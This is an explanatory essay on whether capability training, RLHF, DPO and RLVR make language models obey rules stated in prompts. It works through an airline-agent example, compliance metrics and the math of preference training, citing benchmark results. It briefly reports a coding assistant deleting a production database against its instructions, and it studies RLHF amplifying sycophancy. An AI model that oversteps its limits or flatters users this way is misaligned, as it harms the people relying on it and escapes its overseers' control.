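# Whether Capability and Preference Training Make Language Models Follow Explicit Constraints

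## What an explicit constraint is, and what would count as a guarantee

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. An explicit constraint is a requirement, stated in the model's input, that an output or action either meets or breaks. Companies that build assistants on these models usually steer them with such written rules, such as to answer in French, keep to three paragraphs, or never promise a refund above 50 dollars. Developers train the models mainly for general ability and for answers that people like, and researchers disagree about how far that training also makes a model follow rules that first appear in a prompt. This matters in practice because some of these systems now act without a person checking each step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,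 2026) describes a case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

Suppose an airline uses a language model to chat with customers and call functions that read and write its booking database. The airline gives the model three rules. It must not change basic-economy tickets, it must get the customer's confirmation before any change, and it must answer in at most 80 words. The first two rules are simplified from the policy that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote for a simulated airline in *τ-bench*. The original policy lets holders of basic-economy tickets pay to change cabin, though they may not change flights, and it requires the agent to list the details of the action and get an explicit "yes". The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps that confirmation rule. The word limit is an addition, similar to constraints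 that ordinary users attach to requests. Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give "only answer with yes or no" as a typical case.

Write x for the context, meaning the rules, the conversation so far and whatever the agent has read from the database. Write y for the model's next message or function call. A constraint is then a yes/no function c(x, y), equal to 1 if y meets the rule in context x and 0 if y breaks it. For the airline:

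- c₁(x, y) = 0 if y is a call that changes a basic-economy reservation, and 1 otherwise.
- c₂(x, y) = 0 if y is a call that changes a booking and x contains no confirmation of that change, and 1 otherwise.
- c₃(x, y) = 0 if y is a message of more than 80 words, and 1 otherwise.

The agent complies at a given step if c₁, c₂ and c₃ all equal 1, and a conversation complies if every step does. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in nearly the same way. An instruction x includes a set of constraints, and the response must satisfy all of them.

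Sometimes no useful response y satisfies every constraint. For example, a reservation in the simulated airline can include five passengers, and an agent required to list every detail of a change for all five may not be able to do so in 80 words. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort constraints into ten types in *CFBench*, a Chinese-language benchmark. One type is contradictory constraints, which they found to be common in the logs of real requests. Any guarantee of full compliance must therefore specify what the agent should do when constraints conflict.

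### Kinds of constraint

The word limit and the ticket rule are hard constraints because a program can check them by counting to 80 or looking up a cabin class. If the airline also wanted a warm tone, that constraint would be soft, since somebody would have to judge the result. "Hard" and "soft" describe only how a constraint is checked, not how much it matters. The confirmation rule falls in between because code can find the word "yes", but interpreting "yes, if it costs nothing" takes judgement.

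In practice, a verifier, either code or a judging model, stands in for c, and verifiers make mistakes. Peng and colleagues tested verifiers by having them pick which of two responses followed the instruction better. Code alone picked correctly 60.6% of the time when the worse response broke a hard constraint, and 13.2% of the time when it broke a soft one. A reasoning model acting as judge scored 31.5% and 48.1%. It did worst on length and keywords, which involve counting. Every compliance rate in this field includes some verifier error.

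The ticket rule and the word limit are outcome constraints, because they limit what the agent produces. The confirmation rule is a process constraint, because it limits how the agent produces it, and the final booking looks the same whether or not the agent asked first. Yao and colleagues score a conversation by comparing the final database with the one end state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and by checking that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. They acknowledge that an agent can therefore earn full marks after processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

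A developer may want some rules to hold in every deployment, such as a ban on helping to build weapons, and can train the model on them directly. All three airline rules depend on context. Another airline may allow changes to its cheapest tickets, and even within this one the same function call is correct for an economy booking and a violation for a basic-economy booking. The model therefore has to take the rule from x rather than rely on habits learned in training. Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy matters by deleting it from the prompt. The success rate of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, whose rules are close to common sense, and from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. A model can thus seem to follow a policy when it is doing what it would have done without it.

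### The training pipeline

Developers train most current assistants in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it for the openly documented Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Preference training then uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and train the language model to score well on it; direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this approach with about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs.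 The contractors also marked whether an output satisfied the constraint in the instruction, but the reward model learned from the rankings. Recent pipelines often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a verifier. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, says that preference training uses a learned judge, while RLVR uses a program such as a unit test. Ettinger and colleagues apply RLVR to mathematics, code and precise instruction following. Of these stages, only RLVR can put c, or a verifier's estimate of it, directly into the training signal, and only for constraints that somebody has found a way to check.

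### Four meanings of "guarantee"

An airline that wants a "guarantee" that its agent will follow the rules could mean any of four things. Let D be the distribution of contexts the agent encounters in use.

1. No violation on any input: for every x, the system never produces a y with c(x, y) = 0.
2. A bounded violation rate with stated confidence: the chance of a violation under D is at most ε, and the method behind that statement gives a false bound at most a share δ of the time.
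3. A low average rate: violations are rare across ordinary use, say 1%, with no margin of error attached and no claim about particular kinds of case.
4. A good benchmark score: on a fixed set of test prompts, a verifier passed most of the outputs.

The airline can have the first of these guarantees for its ticket rule if the booking system itself rejects every change to a basic-economy reservation. The software around the model then provides the guarantee, which holds however badly the model behaves, as long as the software is correct and the agent has no other way into the database. Yao and colleagues built some restrictions into their functions this way. For example, a function returns an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile. But they left the agent to follow the basic-economy rule. No such barrier exists for a warm tone, because any filter would be only as reliable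 as its method of judging tone.

Bounding the agent's violation rate requires testing, and the number of tests needed grows quickly as the bound gets smaller. Suppose the agent never breaks the ticket rule in 300 independent test conversations drawn from D. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% would have no violations in 300 conversations with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 conversations without a violation. Rabanser and colleagues cite a still lower target from aviation, where the US regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A bound from testing also stops applying when D changes, for instance when the airline rewrites its policy or customers learn a phrase that confuses the agent.

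An average can also hide how violations are distributed. A violation rate of 1% may mean that every customer faces a 1-in-100 risk, or that the agent fails every time for the 1% of customers with some unusual kind of booking. The second agent is easier to repair once someone has found the fault, but much worse for those customers until then. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the rest of the time could still score well. A bound on an average can hide concentrated failures too, unless the tester computes a separate bound for each group of cases.

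The benchmark score is the weakest of the four, and the one that developers publish most readily. It applies to the airline only to the extent that the test resembles the airline's traffic and the grading is right. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models overfit strongly to the small set of constraints in the usual tests and do not generalize well to new ones. The grading can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks by Yao and colleagues because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

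### How rates combine

Suppose an agent works under ten constraints and meets each of them 97% of the time. If the failures are independent, it meets all ten with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one reply in four violates at least one constraint. Without independence, the probability could range from 70%, if the failures never overlap, to 97%, if they always coincide. Ten constraints is a realistic number, since the airline policy by Yao and colleagues contains well over ten rules. For 99% of replies to meet all ten, the agent would have to meet each constraint about 99.9% of the time, again assuming independence.

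For this reason researchers report two figures. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of single constraints met; prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model meets every constraint. Zhang and colleagues define them as follows, for m prompts of which the i-th has nᵢ constraints, with sᵢⱼ = 1 if the model met constraint j of prompt i:

- constraint level: (1/m) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ
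- prompt level: (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ = 1 only if every sᵢⱼ for that prompt is 1

A response that meets three of four constraints adds 0.75 to the first sum and nothing to the second. The second sum matters to the airline because a short, courteous reply that changes the wrong ticket still fails.

Repetition has much the same effect. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a test can identify the one good answer, but a customer gets only one conversation. With a 90% chance of success per attempt, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 0.9⁴, about 66%. To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the s successes, and computes C(s, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of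 ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on a task has an estimated pass^4 of 1/5 on that task, since only one of the five possible sets of four runs excludes the failure.

The figure of 66% assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, both the average and pass^4 are 90%. Comparing pass^k with the average therefore gives some idea of whether failures are scattered or concentrated. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks. If every task had been equally difficult for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured roughly 25%. Much of the failure was therefore concentrated in particular tasks, though there were still plenty of tasks where GPT-4o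 succeeded on one run and failed on another.

### The two positions

On one view, compliance comes with general ability and preference training, and will keep improving as models do. The reasoning is that following a rule requires understanding it and noticing when it applies, and better models do both better. Ouyang and colleagues provided early evidence for this view when they found that their preference-trained models followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, the pre-trained model they started from. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the more general argument that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept it in the limit, since an agent that never errs is trivially consistent, but hold that current models are far from that limit and that two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. Some of their own data still support the optimistic view, since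 across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest broke rules markedly less often, and the most capable model from each provider complied best.

The rival view is that compliance needs its own training signal or enforcement from outside the model. Ouyang and colleagues supplied early evidence for this view too, since their models did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints or called for a set number of sentences. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over the same two years, and hardly any in consistency between runs. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), a study by the research team of the chatbot vendor Yellow.ai, reports that the model with the fewest violations was also among the most accurate, which fits the first view. But it also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini broke fewer instructions than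 GPT-4.1 mini while answering less accurately. Pyatkin and colleagues improved compliance by rewarding it directly, as did Peng and colleagues.

Rising compliance in newer models does not by itself show which view is right. If developers now include constraint checks in RLVR, as Ettinger and colleagues do, a newer model may comply better because it is more capable or because its developer trained it to comply. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that deliberate training produced the safety gains they measured, but they cannot confirm it because the leading companies keep their pipelines private. The two views may also concern different guarantees. General progress could make the average violation rate very low without giving the airline a bound it can state, let alone a promise about every input. To separate the causes, researchers need to measure compliance before and after each training stage,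 which requires developers to release a checkpoint from each one, as Ettinger and colleagues have done for Olmo 3.

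## What pre-training teaches about following rules

In pre-training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower a single number, the cross-entropy loss. For a text made of the tokens w₁ to w_N, it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log p_θ(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

Here p_θ(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to the j-th token given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to what people wrote. The formula has no term for rules, but the training text contains many, such as word limits in exam questions and requests for one-line answers in forum posts. The text that follows a rule often depends on it, so a model that uses the rule predicts that text better.

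Suppose half the questions in a body of text ask for a yes-or-no answer. Writers start their replies with "yes" or "no" 90% of the time after those questions and 10% of the time after the others. A model that ignores the request can at best assign a 50% probability to a reply starting with "yes" or "no", which gives an average loss of 0.69 on that prediction. A model that uses the request can reduce the loss to 0.33, so training pushes the model to use it. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) proposes that models learn to process instructions in this way, for example from question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange.

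In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found signs of such learning in two base models, which have had only pre-training. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a response written for a different instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after fine-tuning on instructions (77.4%). OLMo-7B did so 74.5% of the time, although its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pre-training.

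Neither base model was much use as an assistant, though. A judging model preferred Llama-2-7B's answers to those of its fine-tuned counterpart only 2.4% of the time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical example of failure: a base model that receives an article and a request to summarize it in three sentences will probably continue the article instead. The model assigns the right response a higher probability than a response to a different request, but a lower probability than more of the article. When Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions removed, its win rate rose to 43.3%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Applying three hand-written adjustments to the base model's word probabilities, one of which gradually increased the chance of stopping, produced a win rate of 24.4%.

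These results concern whether a model answers the request at all. A tiramisu recipe is easy to tell from a reply about something else. The ranking test does not measure whether the model prefers an 80-word recipe to a 90-word one.

### What the loss leaves open

In the yes-or-no example, one writer in ten ignored the request. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match what writers do, so the best predictor gives a 10% probability to an answer that ignores the request. A model that always complied would have a higher loss. As a model gets better at prediction, it matches writers' habits more closely, so it complies more often only where the context suggests a careful writer.

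The loss is also an average over tokens, while a single token can break a rule. Suppose a prompt bans a word, but the model still gives that word a probability of 0.01% at every position. Over 2,000 tokens, the chance of using it at least once is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Yet on text that keeps the rule, this model's loss per token is only 0.0001 higher than that of an otherwise identical model that never uses the word. If the loss is around 2, that is one part in 20,000. Fixing the fault would therefore barely lower the pre-training loss, even though it would prevent violations in nearly one in five replies of that length.

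The 18% figure, like the earlier one for ten constraints, is based on an assumption of independence. Under that assumption, the chance of a slip per token would have to fall to about one in 200,000 to bring the chance of a slip in 2,000 tokens below 1%.

Training alone can never reduce a banned word's probability to exactly zero, because the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every token some probability. The software that picks the tokens can discard unlikely ones. A common method, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total of, say, 90% of the probability. This would usually remove a banned word with a probability of 0.01%, but it doesn't help when the banned word is likely.

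Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured that case in a small post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana recorded how probable the word was without a ban, then banned it and sampled 16 answers per prompt with top-p at 90%. The model used the banned word in 5% of answers when its original probability had been below 20%, and in 44% when it had been 80% or more. In 27% of the failures, naming the banned word had made it more probable. The test is harsh because the model had to answer in exactly one word and often had no other correct word to give. But the pattern fits a model in which the likely continuation competes with the permitted one and is often produced instead.

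### Probability on consistent answers

A model can also satisfy a constraint by luck. IFEval is a standard set of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. *DIAL* (2026) reports that models passed about 10% of the time even when the instruction was left out of the prompt. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) correct for luck in ModelLog, a framework for measuring how far pre-trained models satisfy logical constraints.

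ModelLog treats "this word is an acceptable continuation here" as a statement that is true with some probability, and combines such statements into formulas. For example, if "dog" is acceptable after "A golden retriever is a", then "mammal" should be too. The score P(F) of a formula F is the total probability of the true/false assignments that satisfy it. Raw token probabilities would not work because acceptable words split the probability between them. After "A computer is not an", one small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55%, since about 50 other words were also plausible. Richardson and colleagues therefore scale up each word's odds according to the number of plausible alternatives.

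They then compare P(F) with P₀(F), the score from flipping a coin for each statement. "If a, then b" is false in only one of four combinations, so coin flips satisfy it 75% of the time. The corrected score is

ρ = (P(F) − P₀(F)) / (1 − P₀(F)),

which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect satisfaction. The correction can reverse a verdict. Google's Gemma-3-12B gave average probabilities of 0.70 to the narrower statements ("dog") and 0.45 to the broader ones ("mammal"). Entering these averages into the formula gives P(F) = 1 − 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.62, which sounds respectable but is worse than coin flips. For Gemma-3-270M, a model 44 times smaller, the same sum gives 0.84.

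Richardson and colleagues tested 12 pre-trained models from three families on facts from public databases. The table shows the percentage of examples on which each family's smallest and largest models did better than a coin flip.

| Constraint | Coin flips satisfy it | Gemma-3, 270M → 12B | Llama-3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a, then b | 75% | 80 → 45 | 69 → 50 | 83 → 64 |
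| If a and b, then c | 87.5% | 81 → 40 | 53 → 35 | 76 → 56 |
| A statement or its negation, not both | 50% | 19 → 19 | 23 → 23 | 17 → 21 |
| One of two categories, not both | 50% | 49 → 55 | 64 → 60 | 58 → 66 |
| One of two places, not both | 50% | 19 → 24 | 32 → 16 | 9 → 13 |

Scores on negation stayed near 20% at every size, and scores on the two kinds of implication fell as models grew. Larger models may do worse on implication because they have learned more exactly what people say, and people call a golden retriever a dog far more often than a mammal. Richardson and colleagues caution that larger models are not worse reasoners overall. The scores for places also depend heavily on the scaling method. Two alternatives raised Gemma-3-12B's score from about 20% to 44% and 59%. Scores on negation stayed low under every method. All of these tests use single-word facts, so they test how consistent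 a pre-trained model's predictions are, and only indirectly whether it would obey an airline's ticket rule.

ModelLog also expresses the next-token loss as one long formula, which is true only if every word in the text was acceptable where it stood. For n words, only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false satisfies the formula, so it is as demanding as a formula can be. Richardson and colleagues think this may be part of why models learn so much from the loss. But the formula contains only positive statements about words that appeared. A model can learn from text that "alcohol" fits after "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but nothing in the loss directly requires "alcohol" to be unlikely when "not" is removed. Adding such relations to pre-training may not easily fix this, because they are weaker formulas and could give a weaker training signal. Richardson and colleagues did not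 train a model to find out.

### Habit against instruction

Continuing a pattern usually lowers the next-token loss, but an instruction can forbid the pattern. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) test which one models follow when the two conflict. For example, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The experimenters then insert N ready-made turns in which the assistant answers "EU", and the user asks one more question. The model complies if it answers "USA". Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models at 12 values of N between 1 and 50, with 35 sets of questions for each value. Five of the main conditions required a fixed phrase like "USA", and eight required a task, such as translating each question into Russian after turns in which the assistant translated into French.

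Averaged over all values of N, the models followed the instruction in 27% of fixed-phrase trials and 43% of task trials. The models differed widely: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the required phrase 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1% of the time. Four models, including GPT-5.2 without reasoning, dropped to 50% or below after a single contrary turn.

Simple copying seems to be part of the explanation. In a follow-up on three models, one-word answers that required reading the question fared about as badly as fixed phrases, while varied sentences on a set topic did at least as well as the tasks. Real assistants seldom give the same one-word answer fifty times, so the fixed-phrase results probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. Also, not every switch is clearly a mistake. A user who has accepted 43 French translations without complaint may well want French, and one model, Hermes-4 70B, reached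 that conclusion in its reasoning. But an airline's ticket rule still applies after the agent has broken it several times.

General ability, as measured by the graduate-level science test GPQA, had no significant correlation with compliance on fixed phrases and a weak one on tasks (r = 0.35, p = 0.24), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Letting a model reason before it answered made a much larger difference. Hermes-4 70B's compliance rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2's rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on tasks, though the main results put its fixed-phrase figure without reasoning at 10%. Models sometimes failed even after reasoning correctly. In one case, Hermes-4 worked out that the response should be "USA" and then answered "EU".

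Some of a model's habits come from training instead of the conversation. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists conventions common in fine-tuning data, such as commented code, readable text and correct answers, and tests whether models follow instructions to do the opposite. It has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. Judge models score the answers with 98% accuracy, measured against human experts. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 did best with 76%, and the instruct version of Qwen3-30B did worst with 30%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

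Larger Qwen3 models generally scored higher than smaller ones, and "thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, scored higher than "instruct" versions, which do not. In English, the instruct version of Qwen3-235B scored 40% overall and the thinking version 54%. On instructions to give a wrong answer on purpose or use unusual formatting, the instruct version scored 22% and the thinking version 58%. But when told to write code without comments, the instruct version scored 85% and the thinking version 80%.

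Training examples usually pose accurate, answerable questions, but one part of the test poses faulty questions that the model has to correct. On these, however, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B did worse than the instruct version, scoring 6% against 35% in English. It also did worse in Chinese, as did the thinking version of Qwen3-30B in both languages. Reasoning does not make this failure inevitable, since o3 scored 57% on the same English questions. The two Qwen3 versions also differ in their post-training, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the one with Hermes-4, where Camassa and Shiller switched reasoning on and off in a single model.

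### Whether pre-training is the cause

Both kinds of failure look like leftovers of next-token prediction, but both studies tested only models that had also gone through post-training. Camassa and Shiller came closest to testing a base model, by testing OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed the instruction in 4% of trials, both for fixed phrases and for tasks. DPO raised this to 11% for fixed phrases and 22% for tasks, and RLVR did not raise it further. Preference training thus made this model more resistant to the pattern, though by the sixteenth contrary turn its compliance on fixed phrases was zero at every stage. The initial 4% could be a result of pre-training or of supervised fine-tuning.

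Some failures show clear signs of post-training. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase was true or agreed with its training ("I love being helpful") and 6% of the time when the phrase was false or contradicted its training. A preference for being helpful is unlikely to come from web text. Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the habits they found to fine-tuning data, but published code also has comments and edited prose has few deliberate mistakes, so their results do not show whether the habits came from fine-tuning or pre-training.

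Post-training can also make a model rely less on its prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruct models from three families on prompts that contain a short false statement. The instruct models were much less likely to go along with the statement and more likely to answer from memory. This helps when the prompt gets a fact wrong. The experiment did not test rules, but the same change could make models worse at following them, because a context-dependent constraint exists only in the prompt.

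Even testing every checkpoint might not separate the causes cleanly, because the boundary between the training stages is becoming less clear. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes pre-training on instruction-and-answer pairs made from ordinary documents, so the base model practises following instructions before post-training begins. The larger of its two experiments used about 300 billion tokens of these pairs. Developers can also skip preference training and start verifier training from a base model, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with Qwen2.5.

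## Why a preferred answer can still break a rule

Preference training replaces the next-token loss with judgements of whole answers by people or other models. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent about baggage, and the 80-word limit applies. One answer has 75 words and leaves out the fee for a second bag, while the other has 110 words and includes it. A rater who cares most about completeness picks the longer answer, so the training data record the rule-breaking answer as the better one.

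### From judgements to a trained model

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model r, which gives each answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1, and a 95% chance if they differ by 3. If y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l is the other, fitting r means minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all the pairs.

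The developers then train the language model, or policy π, to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from settling on one high-scoring answer.

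The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for r gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so Z(x) cancels, and the loss for one pair becomes

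−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the DPO loss. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. None of these formulas includes the constraint function c, so a rule can influence training only through the raters' choices.

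### The odds of a violation

The formula for π* shows how much influence those choices have. Let q be the probability that the reference model breaks a given rule in context x. Add up π* over all the answers that break the rule, do the same for all the answers that keep it, and divide the first sum by the second. Z(x) cancels again, leaving

odds of a violation after training = q/(1 − q) × M₀/M₁

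where M₀ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's violating answers and M₁ is the same average over its complying answers. Now define Δ = β log(M₁/M₀), the net reward advantage of complying. Then

odds after = odds before × exp(−Δ/β)

If all complying answers have one score and all violating answers have another, Δ is the difference between the two scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an equivalent formula for any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not.

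Suppose the reference model breaks the rule 20% of the time, so the odds of a violation are 0.25. If Δ/β = 3, the odds fall to 0.012 and the violation rate to about 1.2%. If raters prefer answers that break the rule, so that Δ/β = −1, the odds rise to 0.68 and the violation rate to about 40%. A slight preference among raters can produce either result. If β = 0.1, all complying answers score the same, and all violating answers score the same, then Δ/β = 3 means that raters choose the complying answer 57% of the time, and Δ/β = −1 means that they choose it 47.5% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the actual shifts are usually smaller.

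The exponential factor is never zero, so preference training, like pre-training, cannot guarantee compliance on every input. It could in principle make violations very rare, but cutting them from 20% to one in 100,000 would take a Δ/β of about 10.

Lowering β, which lets the policy move further from the reference, can increase violations. Suppose every complying answer scores 1, while 99% of violating answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Complying answers then score 0.95 points higher on average. If the reference policy violates the rule 20% of the time, violations fall to 14% at β = 2 but rise to 88% at β = 0.5, because the exponential weighting strongly favors the few violations that score 5. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind to show that stronger optimization can reverse the direction of the effect.

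Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled N answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. Increasing N produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others. Sycophancy doesn't itself break a rule, but the same mathematics applies to answers that do. They also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing the behaviour. Applying it requires a detector for the behaviour, which for an explicit constraint means a verifier.

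### Length as a test case

An answer that raters prefer for its length can break a word limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that people and judging models tend to favour longer answers, and that training on their preferences tends to lengthen a model's output. The study added a word limit to each of 802 general prompts, set to the length of the shortest answer from three leading models of the time. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37% and Llama 3 8B Instruct 7%. Preference training is probably not the only cause, since base models did worse. Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit 63% of the time as a base model and 28% as a finished chat model.

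Some preference data still favour longer answers. Developers can easily make pairs by treating a strong model's answer as the chosen one and a weak model's answer as the rejected one. In pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that the chosen answer was longer 81% of the time, with a median difference of 524 characters. The chosen answer was longer in 87% of Gemma 2 pairs, but in only 44–48% of pairs from two Olmo 2 models of different sizes. Ettinger and colleagues used the same two Qwen3 models, in their thinking mode, to make pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning models. For the Olmo 3 versions that answer directly, they adjusted the lengths in the preference data to encourage concise answers.

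Correcting a general bias toward long answers does not teach a model to obey a length limit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them. A fixed preference for brevity would help the airline's agent stay within 80 words, but it would make an answer more likely to fall short when a user asks for at least 800.

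Preference pairs can teach a model to follow a length limit if the limit helps decide which answer is preferred. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* started with 3,200 ordinary preference pairs, and the chosen answer was clearly longer in 1,894 of them. It then created new pairs by adding length limits to the prompts. When a limit fell between the lengths of the two answers, the shorter one became the preferred answer, even if raters had originally chosen the longer one. This reversed the label in 1,083 of the new pairs. Training on the original and new pairs with the unchanged DPO loss produced a model that broke fewer limits than existing instruction-following models and gave better answers under a limit.

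### What a pair of answers leaves out

A rater's choice shows which answer the rater thinks is better, but not whether either one is acceptable. If both baggage answers exceed the 80-word limit, the rater still picks one, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other even though it breaks the rule. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so no particular score can separate answers that follow a rule from answers that break it.

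Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn to score one kind of answer above another only from pairs that contain one of each. Pairs with one compliant answer and one violation may be scarce when the constraints are difficult. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints, and the models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of their answers. If two answers each complied 20% of the time, independently, 64% of pairs would contain two violations and 32% would contain exactly one. The real share of mixed pairs would be lower, because the models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones.

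A correctly labelled mixed pair may also fail to make the complying answer the likelier one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the relation between two answers at the optimum:

log[π*(y_w) / π*(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

Suppose the reference model is 50 times as likely to write a certain 110-word answer as a certain 75-word one, and the shorter answer has a reward advantage of 3β. Training multiplies the shorter answer's probability relative to the longer one's by about 20, but the longer one is still 2.5 times as likely. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair, the reward advantage is large enough to overcome any higher probability the reference model gives the worse answer. Otherwise, the DPO loss can keep falling while the policy is still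 more likely to write the worse answer.

Yang and colleagues' notion of equivalence requires the optimal policy to prefer the answer people prefer, but the original algebra does not need this. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum whichever answer the reference favours, so both can end up favouring the worse answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this about RLHF but regard it as a correct trade-off between reward and the penalty.

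Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a margin to the DPO loss. With a large enough margin, the optimal policy gives every chosen answer in the training data a higher probability than the rejected answer paired with it. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, the method won 32.6% of comparisons, while DPO won 28.9%. "Constrained" refers to the order of the two answers, not to any rule in the prompt. If the chosen answer breaks the airline's limit, the added margin trains the model to prefer that answer more strongly.

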